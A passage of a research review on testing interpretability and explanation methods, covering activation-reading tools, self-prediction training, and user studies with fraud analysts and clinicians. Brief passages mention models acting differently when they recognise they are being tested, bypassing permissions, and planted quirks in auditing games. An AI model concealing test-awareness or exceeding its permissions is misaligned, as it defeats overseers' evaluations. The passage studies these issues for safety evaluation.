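No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini significantly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second model under study, with a reasoning model, and with all 4,433 edits. Neither more queries nor a night of automated attempts to improve the instructions for each tool helped. On the reasoning model, the tools also failed to help with edits the predictor had been unsure about, so the task was not too easy to show a benefit. The result is more credible because all four researchers had helped develop activation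 oracles.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the effective edits and 10% of the ineffective ones, usually towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Two cases from earlier runs show how a tool can help or mislead. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of machine-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The tool's descriptions repeated that phrase and contained nothing about the surrounding code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake if it saw the code alone. In the other, Gemma entered "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, as the channel in a Twitch request. It had copied the name from a default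 setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

### Why success on planted quirks did not carry over

Knowing what caused a behaviour helps in predicting the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causal statements in the output of the natural-language autoencoder, the easiest of the three tools to read. Only 3 of 479 effective edits (0.6%) had an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The figure rose to 1.2% when they checked every position in the conversation, rather than only those the predictor had chosen.

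Weaker clues were more common. A judge model found at least one for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones. But adding this information to a predictor based on the conversation alone raised the AUC by only 0.001, so the clues mostly duplicated information already available from the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something that isn't in the prompt. To find a model's secret word, for example, an investigator can look for active concepts that are absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so an investigator needs to find out which part of the prompt mattered.

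This account fits the earlier finding that narrow training leaves traces even on unrelated texts. But CHIVE's test also differs from an auditing game, because the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge one possible cause. The tools might therefore be poor at judging causes whether or not anyone planted the behaviour. Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying CHIVE's test to models with planted quirks and having the predictor judge whether a given edit would stop the quirk.

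### What the test leaves out

Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test's findings therefore do not apply to steering. The test also left out the gradient and relevance patching, which had consistently helped in Pando.

The test covers only causes that people can find by editing the prompt, without a tool. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates unprompted misbehaviour such as cheating, found that carefully changing the prompt or environment was by far the best way to verify a hypothesis. It also notes that it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed.

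Sam Marks, one of the CHIVE researchers, thinks the test is fair and that its result is a reason to trust these tools less. But in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he argues that the test leaves out the strongest case for them. A model might refrain from harming someone only because it has recognised that it is being tested, without mentioning this. To check, researchers would need a more realistic scenario, which is very hard to build when the harm is killing a person.

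Anthropic uses these tools for such questions when it assesses new models. The summary of *Would this change your answer?* on its research blog notes that the conclusions often depend on an implied counterfactual. For example, a finding that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this illegitimate. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive. That seems right, since the tools have not passed the version of the test whose answers can be checked.

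Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The selection of cases may also favour predictors that only read the conversation. A language model chose the edits after reading the same conversation, so another language model may easily predict which ones matter. The results with GPT and Gemini rule out a peculiarity of Claude models, but all three may still share a way of predicting which edits matter.

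### Are the tools useful for suggesting hypotheses?

Defenders often argue that these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed why a model behaved as it did. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

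The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models trained before the cases were published, and asked for five hypotheses. They repeated this ten times per model and case. For every pairing of model and case, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least six of the ten attempts, and for most pairings it was there in all ten.

So the tool probably wasn't needed to find these hypotheses. But there were only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so the descriptions may have contained hints. A tool would also be useful if it could pick the right guess from a list, but the main experiment found no sign that these tools can. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may still help to scan large numbers of conversations for something unusual, or to guess the quirk of a model organism.

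### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour, using more than 36,000 examples for each. The larger model had carried out its own investigations, so it was not merely learning from a stronger model.

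They then planted hints, which had not been part of the training, and asked each model whether removing the hint would change its answer. The hint was either a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal conflict or a cue in an exam question. The first figure in each cell is the share of influenced answers that the model detected, and the second is the share of uninfluenced answers it wrongly reported as influenced.

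| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| 8B, exam cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| 397B, opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| 397B, exam cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Both models improved on both kinds of hint. This is wider transfer than in Hase and Potts, who found none between hints and general questions. The answers are still far from reliable, since the larger model missed 89% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict. Its AUC was better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, because it ranked the cases fairly well but rarely answered yes.

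The training also helped on new investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated tool that tries to provoke misbehaviour. On these, both models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus. On the unfiltered edits from ordinary conversations, they exceeded it by 0.015 and 0.033, so it is possible to do slightly better than Opus does by reading the conversation.

When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the smaller Qwen model's data, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on Llama's data, likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The training probably taught the models what a given model tends to do, and they do not seem to have learned to observe themselves.

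An explanation would be more useful to a user than a yes or no, because it can name a cause that nobody suspected. When the researchers trained the models to write explanations, these helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Self-explanations and neighbouring cases

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report better results for explanations from models without special training. They gave 18 models cases from seven datasets, such as descriptions of heart patients or employees, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case. Except in the dataset of moral dilemmas, the second case was real and differed from the first in at most two features. Using real cases avoids artificial edits that describe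 patients who could not exist.

Their score is

gain = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>),

where *A* is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a gain of 35%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the models.

Most of this gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's own explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer (28–33%, compared with 30–36%). They see the difference of 2 to 4 points as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own decisions. The CHIVE experiment with Qwen and Llama did not find such knowledge. The rest of the gain may come from reasoning that many models share, or from context that any sensible explanation provides.

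Stronger predictors also benefited less from explanations. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 11.9 points, but raised that of Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate predictor without them, by only 4.8. Part of the benefit came from correcting a bias. Predictors expected the answer to change too often, and explanations reduced this error by a third to a half.

In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The average gain on moral dilemmas was only 6%, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, meaning its explanations made predictions worse. In a smaller test on social bias, two models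 had gains of 3% and 9%.

Hong and Roth also tested human observers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive. But in the CHIVE experiments, explanations from untrained models did not help predictors at all. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A patient description has about ten named features, and an explanation can mention every one that mattered. In an open conversation, the cause may be a single word or the order of a list, which the explanation may not mention.

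## Experiments with experts on their own tasks

For most users, predicting a model's answers is a proxy for their real task. A fraud analyst wants to know whether a payment is fraudulent, and an accurate explanation of the fraud model may not help with that. It helps only if the analyst notices the relevant part, works out what it means for this payment, and makes a better decision as a result. The explanation may also accurately describe a model that is wrong about the payment, or contain only facts the analyst has already checked.

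### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help lay people learn how an image classifier decides. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's decisions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its decisions on seven new images without maps. A method's usefulness after each round is

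utility = accuracy of people trained with the maps / accuracy of people trained without maps.

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second distinguished leaves of two plant families, and the third kit foxes from red foxes. The researchers chose the foxes because the classifier often confused the two species. As a placebo, one group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier. The table gives the utility over all three rounds.

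| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Three methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. Nothing helped with the foxes.

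Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a deletion score, the usual substitute for a known answer. The two were weakly related at best, and the methods that helped least on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. A developer who chooses a heat map method by its deletion score may therefore end up with one of the least useful. Faithfulness could still be useful, since deletion scores can misjudge it.

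Utility was lower when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer learns that the classifier uses the ears, but not which features of the ears it uses. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three pairs of classes.

### The first fraud experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a real fraud-detection system at an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts review the payments whose scores are inconclusive. Three professional analysts judged 1,300 past payments whose true status was known. They first saw only the payment data, then the data with the score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, with red for those that raised the risk and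 green for those that lowered it.

| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and both differences were significant at the researchers' 10% level. The analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but this difference was not significant.

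LIME's explanations also differed a lot from those of TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. The two methods had only 23.5% of their listed features in common. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. Even if that feature always matters to the model, an analyst learns little about a particular payment from seeing it again.

### A design closer to the real job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*. They lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, as in the analysts' normal work, and let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they usually can. Each condition had 500 payments. Two new placebo conditions showed explanations made of random features or of irrelevant ones, such as the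 seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which the researchers call percent dollar regret. With their estimates of the costs, it is

regret = (0.8 × value of good payments rejected + 3 × value of frauds accepted) / (4 × value of all good payments).

The 4 stands for the payment plus later purchases worth three times as much. A rejected customer may pay with another card, so the expected loss is half of the payment and a tenth of the later purchases, or 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Accepting a fraudulent payment costs the retailer the goods, fees and possible penalties. The researchers set these values after the experiment, using transaction data and the analysts' advice.

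Accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. Suppose 15 of 100 equally large payments are fraudulent. Someone who accepts all of them is right 85% of the time but loses 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts were less accurate than that in every condition.

| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
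| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score alone saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, since each escalation counts as a correct decision that takes ten extra minutes. None of the explanations significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree models) and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

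Analysts felt sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower, so they could tell these from plausible ones, but they performed about equally well with either kind. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another checked each one carefully against the data. The analysts wanted to know how often an explanation had been right in the past, and suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so they would not have to scan the whole transaction.

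### Which design choices changed the conclusion

The most important comparison is with the score alone. The score by itself achieved nearly the same accuracy as LIME and saved more time, but without that condition, LIME would seem to have raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and saved 21 seconds. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that an earlier study of five anaesthetists lacked this comparison. The anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the study cannot show whether the explanations contributed anything.

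The choice of cases may explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Analysts who are used to little fraud will accept most payments, which works badly when half of them are fraudulent. But the researchers changed several things at once, and the analysts had more experience by the second experiment, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain.

The choice of measure can also affect which method looks best. LIME had the highest accuracy in the second experiment but also the highest regret, because with it the analysts rejected fewer good payments but also caught fewer frauds than they did with the score alone. These differences were not significant.

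Amarasinghe and colleagues say they reached "drastically different conclusions" from Jesus and colleagues, whose experiment they describe as finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues report no significant gain over the score alone. The two experiments' findings on explanations are therefore consistent, and their results differ mainly on the score.

Neither experiment rules out a modest benefit. In the second, the margin of error on each regret figure was roughly two percentage points, so an explanation that cut regret from 9% to 7% could have gone unnoticed. In both experiments, the conditions also came in a fixed order, with the placebo explanations last, when the analysts had had the most practice at ignoring explanations.

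### Simulated users

Chen and Talwalkar (2023) point out in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that fraud analysts had to take time from their regular work for these experiments. Their group at Carnegie Mellon University therefore proposes a workflow that leaves such experiments until last. Researchers first define a concrete use case with people who know the work. They then choose methods to test, including alternatives that do not explain the model, and narrow the choice with less demanding tests before involving real users. The group adds a test with simulated users to Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

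Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, describe how to run this test. A simulated user is a machine-learning model that gets the same information as a person would:

1. Collect many cases of the task. For each, record what the person would see, such as the payment, the score and a LIME explanation, together with the correct answer.
2. Train a model to predict the correct answer from that information.
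3. Measure its accuracy on new cases.
4. Repeat this for every other explanation method and for the same information without an explanation, then compare the accuracies.

The study compared simulated users with crowd workers on two tasks, with 20 workers per condition. In the first, users had to say whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the second, they had to detect whether missing values in the model's training data had been filled with an average value.

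| Task and information | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a change, with LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of a change, with SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of a change, no explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Filled gaps, with SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Filled gaps, with LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Filled gaps, no explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The best method changed with the task, and the simulated users identified it each time. But they were far more accurate than people, and some of the crowd workers never learned to use LIME's explanations. A good result with simulated users therefore shows only that the explanation contains useful information.

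If a simulated user does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information about the correct answer, which is a good reason to drop it from an expensive experiment. But it could still help a person. Directing attention to the right feature might help a busy analyst, though not a simulated user, which processes all 112 features of a payment at once. An expert may also combine the explanation with knowledge that is not in the data.

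In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the method on the fraud payments. They trained each simulated user on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500. Regret was 9.7% with the score alone, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The differences were not significant, which matches the result for the analysts.

This agreement is weak evidence for simulated users, because neither test could detect moderate differences. On average, the simulated users lost about a quarter less with TreeInterpreter, while the analysts lost slightly more. The simulated users were also no better than the fraud score at predicting the analysts' decisions on individual payments.

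### Matching papers to reviewers

The group's second use case was peer review, in which an editor chooses reviewers for a paper from a list ranked by a matching model. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, replaced the editor's task with a proxy that crowd workers could do. Each of 271 participants read 16 summaries of news stories and had three minutes per summary to pick the matching article from three candidates, with the model's similarity scores to help. In the 12 hard questions, the candidates covered the same topic and differed only in details. The article with the highest score was correct in just a third of these.

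| Highlights shown in the articles | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Words that affected the score, according to SHAP | 35.2% |
| Key sentences chosen by a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

All three differences from the group without highlights were significant, and most participants in every group with highlights thought the highlights were helpful. SHAP lowered accuracy nearly to the model's, possibly because it drew attention to what had influenced a score that was usually wrong. In one example, only the correct article about a volcano mentioned rising rivers, but SHAP did not visibly highlight that passage.

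The best method marks the passages a person needs to compare, which is what the task requires, and does not explain the model. Its advantage may be smaller on other tasks, because Kim and colleagues designed it for this one and had edited some summaries so that a specific detail identified the right article. Chen and Talwalkar count the experiment as evidence about peer review, but no editor took part. It is still unknown whether the method helps people judge a reviewer's expertise from a list of publications.

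### Do explanations protect clinicians from a biased model?

The most serious test of an explanation is whether it stops an expert from following bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

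The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops, 2.3 points allowing for rounding, was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may therefore offer some protection against a biased model, but clinicians who had them still did clearly worse with that model than without AI.

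The bias was a planted shortcut. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that reported a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. To use this warning, a clinician had to recognise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the model was unreliable, and set its advice aside. In the dog-breed experiment, heat maps also did not lead people to reject a model with a shortcut.

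### Explanations of ordinary medical predictions

Other medical experiments have used models without a planted bias. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans with SmoothGrad explanations. The table compares these experiments with Jabbour and colleagues' test of the ordinary model.

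| Task and measure | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In all three experiments, most of the improvement came from the prediction. The extra gain from explanations was not significant for the brain scans or fetal age, and for respiratory failure the confidence intervals with and without explanations largely overlap. Since all three differences favour explanations, they may have a small benefit that each experiment was too small to establish. The effect of explanations on fetal-age estimates also varied between clinicians, which an average can hide.

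*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* measured influence on doctors' decisions instead of accuracy. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. The AI's suggestion strongly affected their choices, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. How useful doctors found the explanations was unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

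Some results are more favourable, but they depend on the cases used. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. With such cases, anything that makes clinicians agree with the AI more often also makes them more accurate, even if it would also lead them to accept wrong advice. A better test includes both correct and wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment of this kind in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. The review also lists it among three experiments in which participants sometimes relied too much on AI.

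### Small studies and other workplaces

Few medical studies are strong enough to be conclusive. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, and the one it considers most rigorous used 118 people who were not medical experts. A 2025 study of eye disease, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, included six ophthalmologists, three of whom were also authors of the paper, with no advance calculation of how many were needed. Placebo explanations are useful even in small studies. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested them by showing doctors shuffled explanations for ten cases without telling them.

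Experts are scarce, so researchers often have each one judge many cases. This makes the estimates for those experts more precise but gives little evidence of how other experts would perform. The three fraud analysts were the only ones available for that job, but another retailer's staff might use explanations differently. Crowd workers are much cheaper. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one more method at about $50 per classifier, but their participants had no expertise and no real decision to make.

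The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers change their goals with the client and the season, so speed may matter more around Black Friday. The analysts also normally get feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment did not provide, and they might learn to use explanations better over several months. If a missed fraud cost the retailer no more than a wrongly rejected payment, LIME's higher accuracy would matter more, and the frauds analysts missed when using it would matter less.

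## Procedures proposed for showing that a method is valid in use

An experiment with experts tests a method only for those experts, their cases and their costs, and few developers can afford to repeat it whenever one of these changes. Experiments with simulated users are cheaper, but they show only that an explanation contains useful information. Researchers have proposed several other procedures that supply part of the missing evidence.

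### Planting known effects in the data under study

A developer can test how a method will behave on a particular dataset by planting known effects in it. The result, which statisticians call a plasmode, keeps the structure of the real data. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, used plasmodes to test audits of language models for bias against combinations of identities.

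Two identities interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Many audits instead flag a combination if it is farther from a reference group than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference group of Hindu men, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, so these audits would flag Muslim women although the identities do not interact.

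To count such false alarms, Rahul and colleagues took language models' real answers to questionnaires about 10,000 invented people, each with six identity attributes. They replaced each person's score with

new score = overall mean + shifts for the person's six identities ± leftover,

where the leftover is the part of the real score that the mean and the shifts don't account for, and its sign is random. With random signs, the leftovers in any group average out to about zero. This removes the interactions but keeps the effect of each identity and the amount of noise. The researchers left some datasets like this, so that every flag was a false alarm. In others, they shifted the scores of a few chosen groups by a known amount.

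One way to check whether a result could be due to chance is to shuffle identities among people. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, so two ordinary effects that only add together can look significant. Rahul and colleagues instead flip the signs of the residuals, which preserves the separate effects. They also replace the usual criterion with a group's distance from the sum of those effects. The table shows the results for 738 pairs of identities.

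| Criterion and chance check | False alarms per dataset, nothing planted | Planted interactions found | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion, shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Usual criterion, flipped leftovers | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Distance from the sum, flipped leftovers | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

The first row has a higher share of planted interactions found than the second, but the datasets with nothing planted show that it is not the better choice.

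Even these datasets can contain unintended effects. Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions. Suppose the underlying rating is 2.0 for the reference group, 2.3 for people with only one of the two identities and 2.6 for people with both. After rounding, the ratings are 2, 2 and 3, so only the combination seems to matter. On rounded answers, the new method flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets with no planted effects, although it is designed to do so in at most 5%. Most published alternatives did so in over 96%.

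On the models' real answers, the new method flagged 3.0% of pairs on average, while the usual criterion with shuffling flagged 7.1%. Rahul and colleagues confirmed the main finding, an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation, by changing only those two labels in a description and asking the model again. But when they repeated the audit of five models with new invented people, only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared. The new sample was half the size, which probably explains some of the losses. Still, a developer should not expect 99% of flags to be correct in use.

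### Why passing proves less than failing

When researchers plant an effect in data, they choose its form, and a method that assumes the same form has an advantage. Karim (2026) demonstrates this in *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify*, using the records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. Karim kept the patients' characteristics, generated new treatments and outcomes with a known treatment effect, and estimated that effect with several methods.

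One simple method predicts the outcome by adding up separate effects. When the data came from a formula of the same form, this method had the smallest typical error, 0.013 against 0.016 and 0.018 for two more elaborate methods. When the outcomes also depended on things the simple formula left out, its error was the largest of the three, 0.028 against 0.015 and 0.019.

The form of the planted effect also mattered in the audits of language models. When Rahul and colleagues planted an interaction in a single questionnaire item, their method found only 53% of the affected groups. A separate regression for each item found 97%, but about half of its flags were wrong. Developers should therefore plant effects of several forms, including some that do not suit their preferred method.

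Karim concludes that a plasmode can refute a general claim about a method but cannot certify the method. As with hand-built networks, one failure is a counterexample, but a success carries over to real data only if those data are about as difficult for the method, which the benchmark cannot establish. A more realistic simulator doesn't solve this problem, because the methods may rank in a different order on real data even when the simulator keeps the benchmark's true effect close to the real one.

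A failure counts against a method only if the data meet the conditions the method requires. Many methods for estimating a treatment's effect need similar patients with and without the treatment. When Karim kept each patient's real treatment, the test became less fair because nearly every combination of characteristics was unique, so it occurred only with the treatment or only without it. The 95% confidence intervals of one flexible method then contained the true effect only 29% of the time, compared with 94% when Karim generated the treatments.

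Planting can also fail unnoticed. *When bad adjustment looks good* (2026), which examines the software package Plasmode 0.1.0, discusses simulations in which the treatment is only weakly related to the patients' characteristics. These simulations contain hardly any bias to correct, so even a badly specified correction can seem to work. Researchers need to check that the data contain what they meant to plant, as Adebayo and colleagues did for hospital tags with their spurious score.

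### A physical system with known causes

The planted part of a plasmode still comes from a formula. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical apparatus in which they controlled the causes. They used it to test causal representation learning, which tries to recover the underlying causes of raw data such as images.

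The apparatus is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera behind them. The researchers set five inputs, namely the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> of the filters. The light that reaches the camera is proportional to

cos²(θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>) + β,

where β is a small positive number, because even crossed filters let some light through. The brightness therefore depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames reveal each angle separately. In a later correction, Gamella and colleagues clarified that different inputs always produce different images. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five inputs, so the images contain enough information.

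They also made a simulated copy of the apparatus, in which a small neural network generates a similar image from the same inputs, without noise. They then tried three methods on real and simulated data.

The first, contrastive learning, uses images from several set-ups, and the researchers shifted a different input in each. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true causes on simulated images, but only 0.285 on real ones. The method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image, but the real light source flickers and the camera adds random errors. The simulated images look much like the real ones, so a developer could not have predicted this failure by judging their realism.

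The other two methods did about equally badly on real and simulated data. Multiview learning, which looks for causes shared by different measurements, recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when one of the measurements was a sensor reading almost identical to the angle. CITRIS, which uses sequences of images, explained only 9% of the variation in the true causes on real data and 12% on simulated data.

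Without the simulated copy, one might have blamed real-world noise for all three failures. Gamella and colleagues had first reproduced the synthetic experiments from the methods' original papers. For two of the three methods, that earlier success did not carry over even to another, fairly simple synthetic dataset.

The test covers only the step from causes to measurements, because the researchers chose the inputs and the relations between them. Gamella and colleagues stress that only failure is informative, since a method that works in the tunnel may still fail on more complex systems. For methods that explain a trained model, such an apparatus would show which relations hold in the data, but not which ones the model uses. For example, a network trained to predict a filter's angle might use the brightness, the reflections or both.

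### Measuring how artificial the test data are

A developer can measure how much test data differs from real data by training a classifier to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues use the same idea as one of their criteria for model organisms. Interpreting the classifier's accuracy is the hard part.

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studied this for models trained on artificial images. The researchers took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four modern image generators. Many of the 32,200 resulting images look like photographs, but a classifier could tell them from real photographs almost perfectly.

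If two sets of images do not overlap, a model's results on one set do not logically restrict its behaviour on the other. To show how large the mismatch can be, Odunlami and colleagues trained networks on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. These networks had error rates of up to 0.5% on generated images and as much as 99.25% on real ones. A small average distance between the datasets does not rule out such a mismatch, because two datasets can be extremely close on such a measure without overlapping.

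Ordinary training would almost never produce such a network. When the researchers trained 90 network designs only on generated images, the designs' error rates on generated and real images were strongly related. For the best of the four generators, error rates on generated images explained 92% of the variation in error rates on real images. This suggests that developers can often use generated images to compare designs, though they still need real images to find the actual error rate.

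So an easily detected difference means that a developer needs evidence that results will transfer. It does not show that they will fail to, because the classifier may rely on traces of the generator that do not affect the method under test. The developer would learn more by finding out which properties differ, such as noise or the correlation between features, and varying them in the synthetic test to see whether the method's score changes. Odunlami and colleagues studied classifiers rather than explanation methods, so the correlation they found may not hold for explanations.

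### Checking whether a ranking transfers

If some real data with known answers exist, researchers can run the same methods on both kinds of data and compare the rankings. Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a synthetic test and 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4 on real data. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of methods and *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. The differences are −1, 1, −2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. The correlation is therefore 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, which sounds like fairly good transfer.

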